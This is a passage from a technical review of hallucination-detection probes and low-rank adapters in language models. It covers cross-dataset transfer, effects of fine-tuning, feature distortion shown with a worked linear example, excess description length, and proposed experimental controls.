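Both probes transferred poorly to new kinds of question. Mrykhin and Malykh trained them on two of the datasets and tested them on the third, using Gemma 3 12B. PEP raised AUROC from 0.549 to 0.625 on TriviaQA and from 0.512 to 0.527 on MedQA, but lowered it from 0.568 to 0.516 on GSM8K. The datasets differ in subject and answer format, but a general check against stored knowledge should have transferred better despite those differences. The training vectors may have learned something closer to what errors look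 like in each dataset.

### Fine-tuning without hallucination labels

If adapters improve detection merely by adapting the model to a task, fine-tuning on correct answers should help too. Hu, Zhang and colleagues tested this in *Small Updates, Big Doubts* (2026) on three models and three question-answering datasets. They trained rank-32 adapters to answer the questions, without hallucination labels, then fitted a new linear probe to the adapted model's hidden states. The table shows probe AUROC before and after LoRA training.

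| Dataset | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen2.5 3B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.809 → 0.864 | 0.856 → 0.865 | 0.867 → 0.868 |
| NQ-Open | 0.753 → 0.722 | 0.760 → 0.727 | 0.775 → 0.728 |
| SQuAD | 0.710 → 0.769 | 0.736 → 0.741 | 0.781 → 0.745 |

On NQ-Open, a set of real search queries, the probe got worse for every model, so fine-tuning doesn't reliably make errors easier to read from the hidden states. The adapted models also gave different answers, which means the probes before and after fine-tuning were tested on different errors. Small changes in the table may therefore mean little.

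Detectors that use only the model's output improved more consistently, by up to 14 points of AUROC. Many of them sample several answers and measure how much the answers disagree. Hu and colleagues link the gains to more uniform answers, which they measured by the spread of answer lengths. Putting a few short examples in the original Llama's prompt made its answers shorter. The sampling detectors then improved on SQuAD, where the spread fell by about half, but not on TriviaQA or NQ-Open, where it didn't fall.

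If an adapter probe runs while the model writes, its scores could rise because the answers have become more uniform, even if the model is no better at detecting false ones. The main results of Obeso and colleagues avoid this problem because every probe scored text from the unaltered model.

In Ridder and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning on correct answers alone also didn't improve detection, but joint training with a detection head did. The detection labels must have supplied something that task training didn't, either information about which signal in the model to expose or a new skill.

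Joint training also changed what Llama 2 wrote. Its hallucination rate fell from 43% to 16% when the supplied documents contained the answer, and from 71% to 11% when they didn't. Fine-tuning on correct answers raised the rate to 61% when the documents contained the answer and lowered it to 27% when they didn't, largely because the model refused far more questions, including ones it could have answered.

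Some of the difference in writing between the two versions may come from their training text, which probably differed. Ordinary fine-tuning used reference answers, while joint training needed answers with token labels, which came from language models. The difference could still be evidence for comparison, since a model that has learned to check its text against the documents could use the same check while writing. But better detection doesn't require a change in writing. Obeso and colleagues kept most of their gain with a penalty that held the output almost constant.

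### How fine-tuning can distort good features

Even if the frozen model has a good error signal, training the head and the adapters together could make that signal less reliable on new data. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, proved that this kind of damage happens in a simple linear model. A version of that model with two inputs shows how the damage occurs.

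Suppose the correct score is $x_1 + x_2$, and the model computes

$$v\,(b_1 x_1 + b_2 x_2)$$

where $v$ is the head and $b_1$ and $b_2$ are the features from earlier training. The features are already perfect, with $b_1 = b_2 = 1$, so the head only has to reach $v = 1$. In the training examples, however, $x_2$ is always 0.

Training a linear probe changes only $v$, which reaches 1, and the model then scores every input correctly. Fine-tuning changes all three numbers, starting from $v = 0$. The gradient for $b_2$ is proportional to $x_2$, which is 0 in every training example, so $b_2$ stays at 1. Meanwhile $v$ and $b_1$ grow together until their product is 1, which happens at $v = 0.79$ and $b_1 = 1.27$ if the steps are small. Every training example now gets the correct score, but a new example with $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = 1$ scores 0.79 instead of 1.

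Stopping early doesn't help, because $v$ is even further from 1 earlier in training. Kumar and colleagues address this by training the head before the rest. In the example, $v$ reaches 1 before fine-tuning begins, so no error remains and the features don't change.

They found the same trade-off in image classifiers on ten pairs of datasets. Full fine-tuning raised average accuracy on familiar data from 83% to 85% but lowered it on new data from 66% to 59%. Training the head before fine-tuning the whole model beat ordinary fine-tuning by 10 points on new data and 1 point on familiar data. The loss on new data depended on the original features being good and the new data being very different from the familiar data.

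Low-rank adapters have less freedom than full fine-tuning, so they may distort the model's features less. Obeso and colleagues train the head and adapters together, so some distortion is still possible. The evidence from hallucination detection is mixed. PEP's loss on GSM8K fits the argument, but Kapoor and colleagues found that adapters transferred between formats better than a frozen probe. Frozen probes can also fail without any distortion. Dubanowska and colleagues found that theirs scored near chance outside the training data. Fitting the head first would be a precaution that takes little extra compute, and comparing this with joint training on new data would show how much distortion matters.

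### Controls for adapter probes

Two checks described earlier, labeling entities by coin toss and testing on entities absent from training, also work for adapters, provided the adapters and head are trained from scratch each time.

A measure from Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, could show how much the adapters learned from the real labels. It starts from the online description length, the number of bits needed to send the labels while the detector is still learning. It then subtracts the bits that the finished detector would need for the same number of new labels:

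$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i) - n\,L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$$

Here $\ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i)$ is the loss on label $i$ before training on it, and $L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$ is the finished detector's average loss on new data. In the earlier example with 1,000 labels, a fast learner needed 310 bits and a slow one needed 670. If both end with a test loss of 0.15 bits per label, their excess description lengths are 160 and 520 bits, respectively.

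Labels shuffled across examples give a value near zero, because nothing in them helps on new data. Random labels that stay fixed for each entity give a positive value if entities recur, and this value estimates how much the adapters have stored about names. *Bits That Count* reports that bringing out an existing ability can take very little information, sometimes a few bits from a single example, while teaching a new one has a different signature. A low value for an adapter probe would therefore suggest that the adapter reads out what the model already computes rather than learning a new comparison. The adapter could still be using surface cues, since a rule like "long titles are usually fake" also takes few bits to learn.

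Running the same adapters on a weaker model tests how much the gain depends on what the model knows. Ridder and colleagues' results for small models come close to this control. After joint training, AUROC was 0.783 for Gemma 3 270M, 0.861 for Qwen3 0.6B, 0.885 for Llama 3.2 1B and 0.927 for Qwen3 4B. Two of the three smallest models beat a frozen Llama 2 7B, which reached 0.789, so detection training can evidently make up for a large difference in size.

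But that task involves checking answers against supplied documents, so a small model can do well without storing the facts. If the adapters compare text with the model's stored knowledge, the weaker model should do much worse on questions that rely on that knowledge. An untrained model is a less useful control for the adapters because it has no learned features for them to use.

In a finer test, researchers could ask a single model, without adapters, for each date or name, then measure the adapters' gain over a linear probe separately for the facts it gets right and those it doesn't. If the adapters learn to compare the text with what the model recalls, the gain should come mostly from facts it can recall. Obeso and colleagues' 904 planted errors could help show whether a probe relies on the surrounding text. Each altered passage has an original with the correct entity in the same place,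 so such a probe would score both versions alike.

A text classifier with about as many trainable parameters as the adapters, and little earlier training on facts, can show how well surface cues predict hallucinations. A second 8-billion-parameter language model would be a worse comparison because it would also have its own stored knowledge, so we would learn little about the cues from beating or matching it.

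Existing text classifiers give only a rough idea of the result. Ridder and colleagues compared LettuceDetect, which uses a small text encoder, with their adapted Qwen3 4B. On questions from RAGTruth, which only LettuceDetect had trained on, LettuceDetect had a token-level AUROC of 0.956 and the Qwen model 0.903, so the text alone was enough for a very high score on familiar data. On Ridder and colleagues' own data, which only the Qwen model had trained on, LettuceDetect scored 0.610 and the Qwen model 0.933. On HDM-Bench, which neither had trained on, LettuceDetect scored 0.690 and the larger Qwen model 0.770.

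A linear probe on the frozen model already detects many of the errors, so surface cues could explain the adapters' gain even if the text classifier alone does worse than the adapter probe. A test of this would combine the classifier's score with the linear probe's, fit the combination on held-out training answers, and compare it with the adapter probe on the same entities. If the combination did as well, surface cues would be enough to account for the gain on that dataset.
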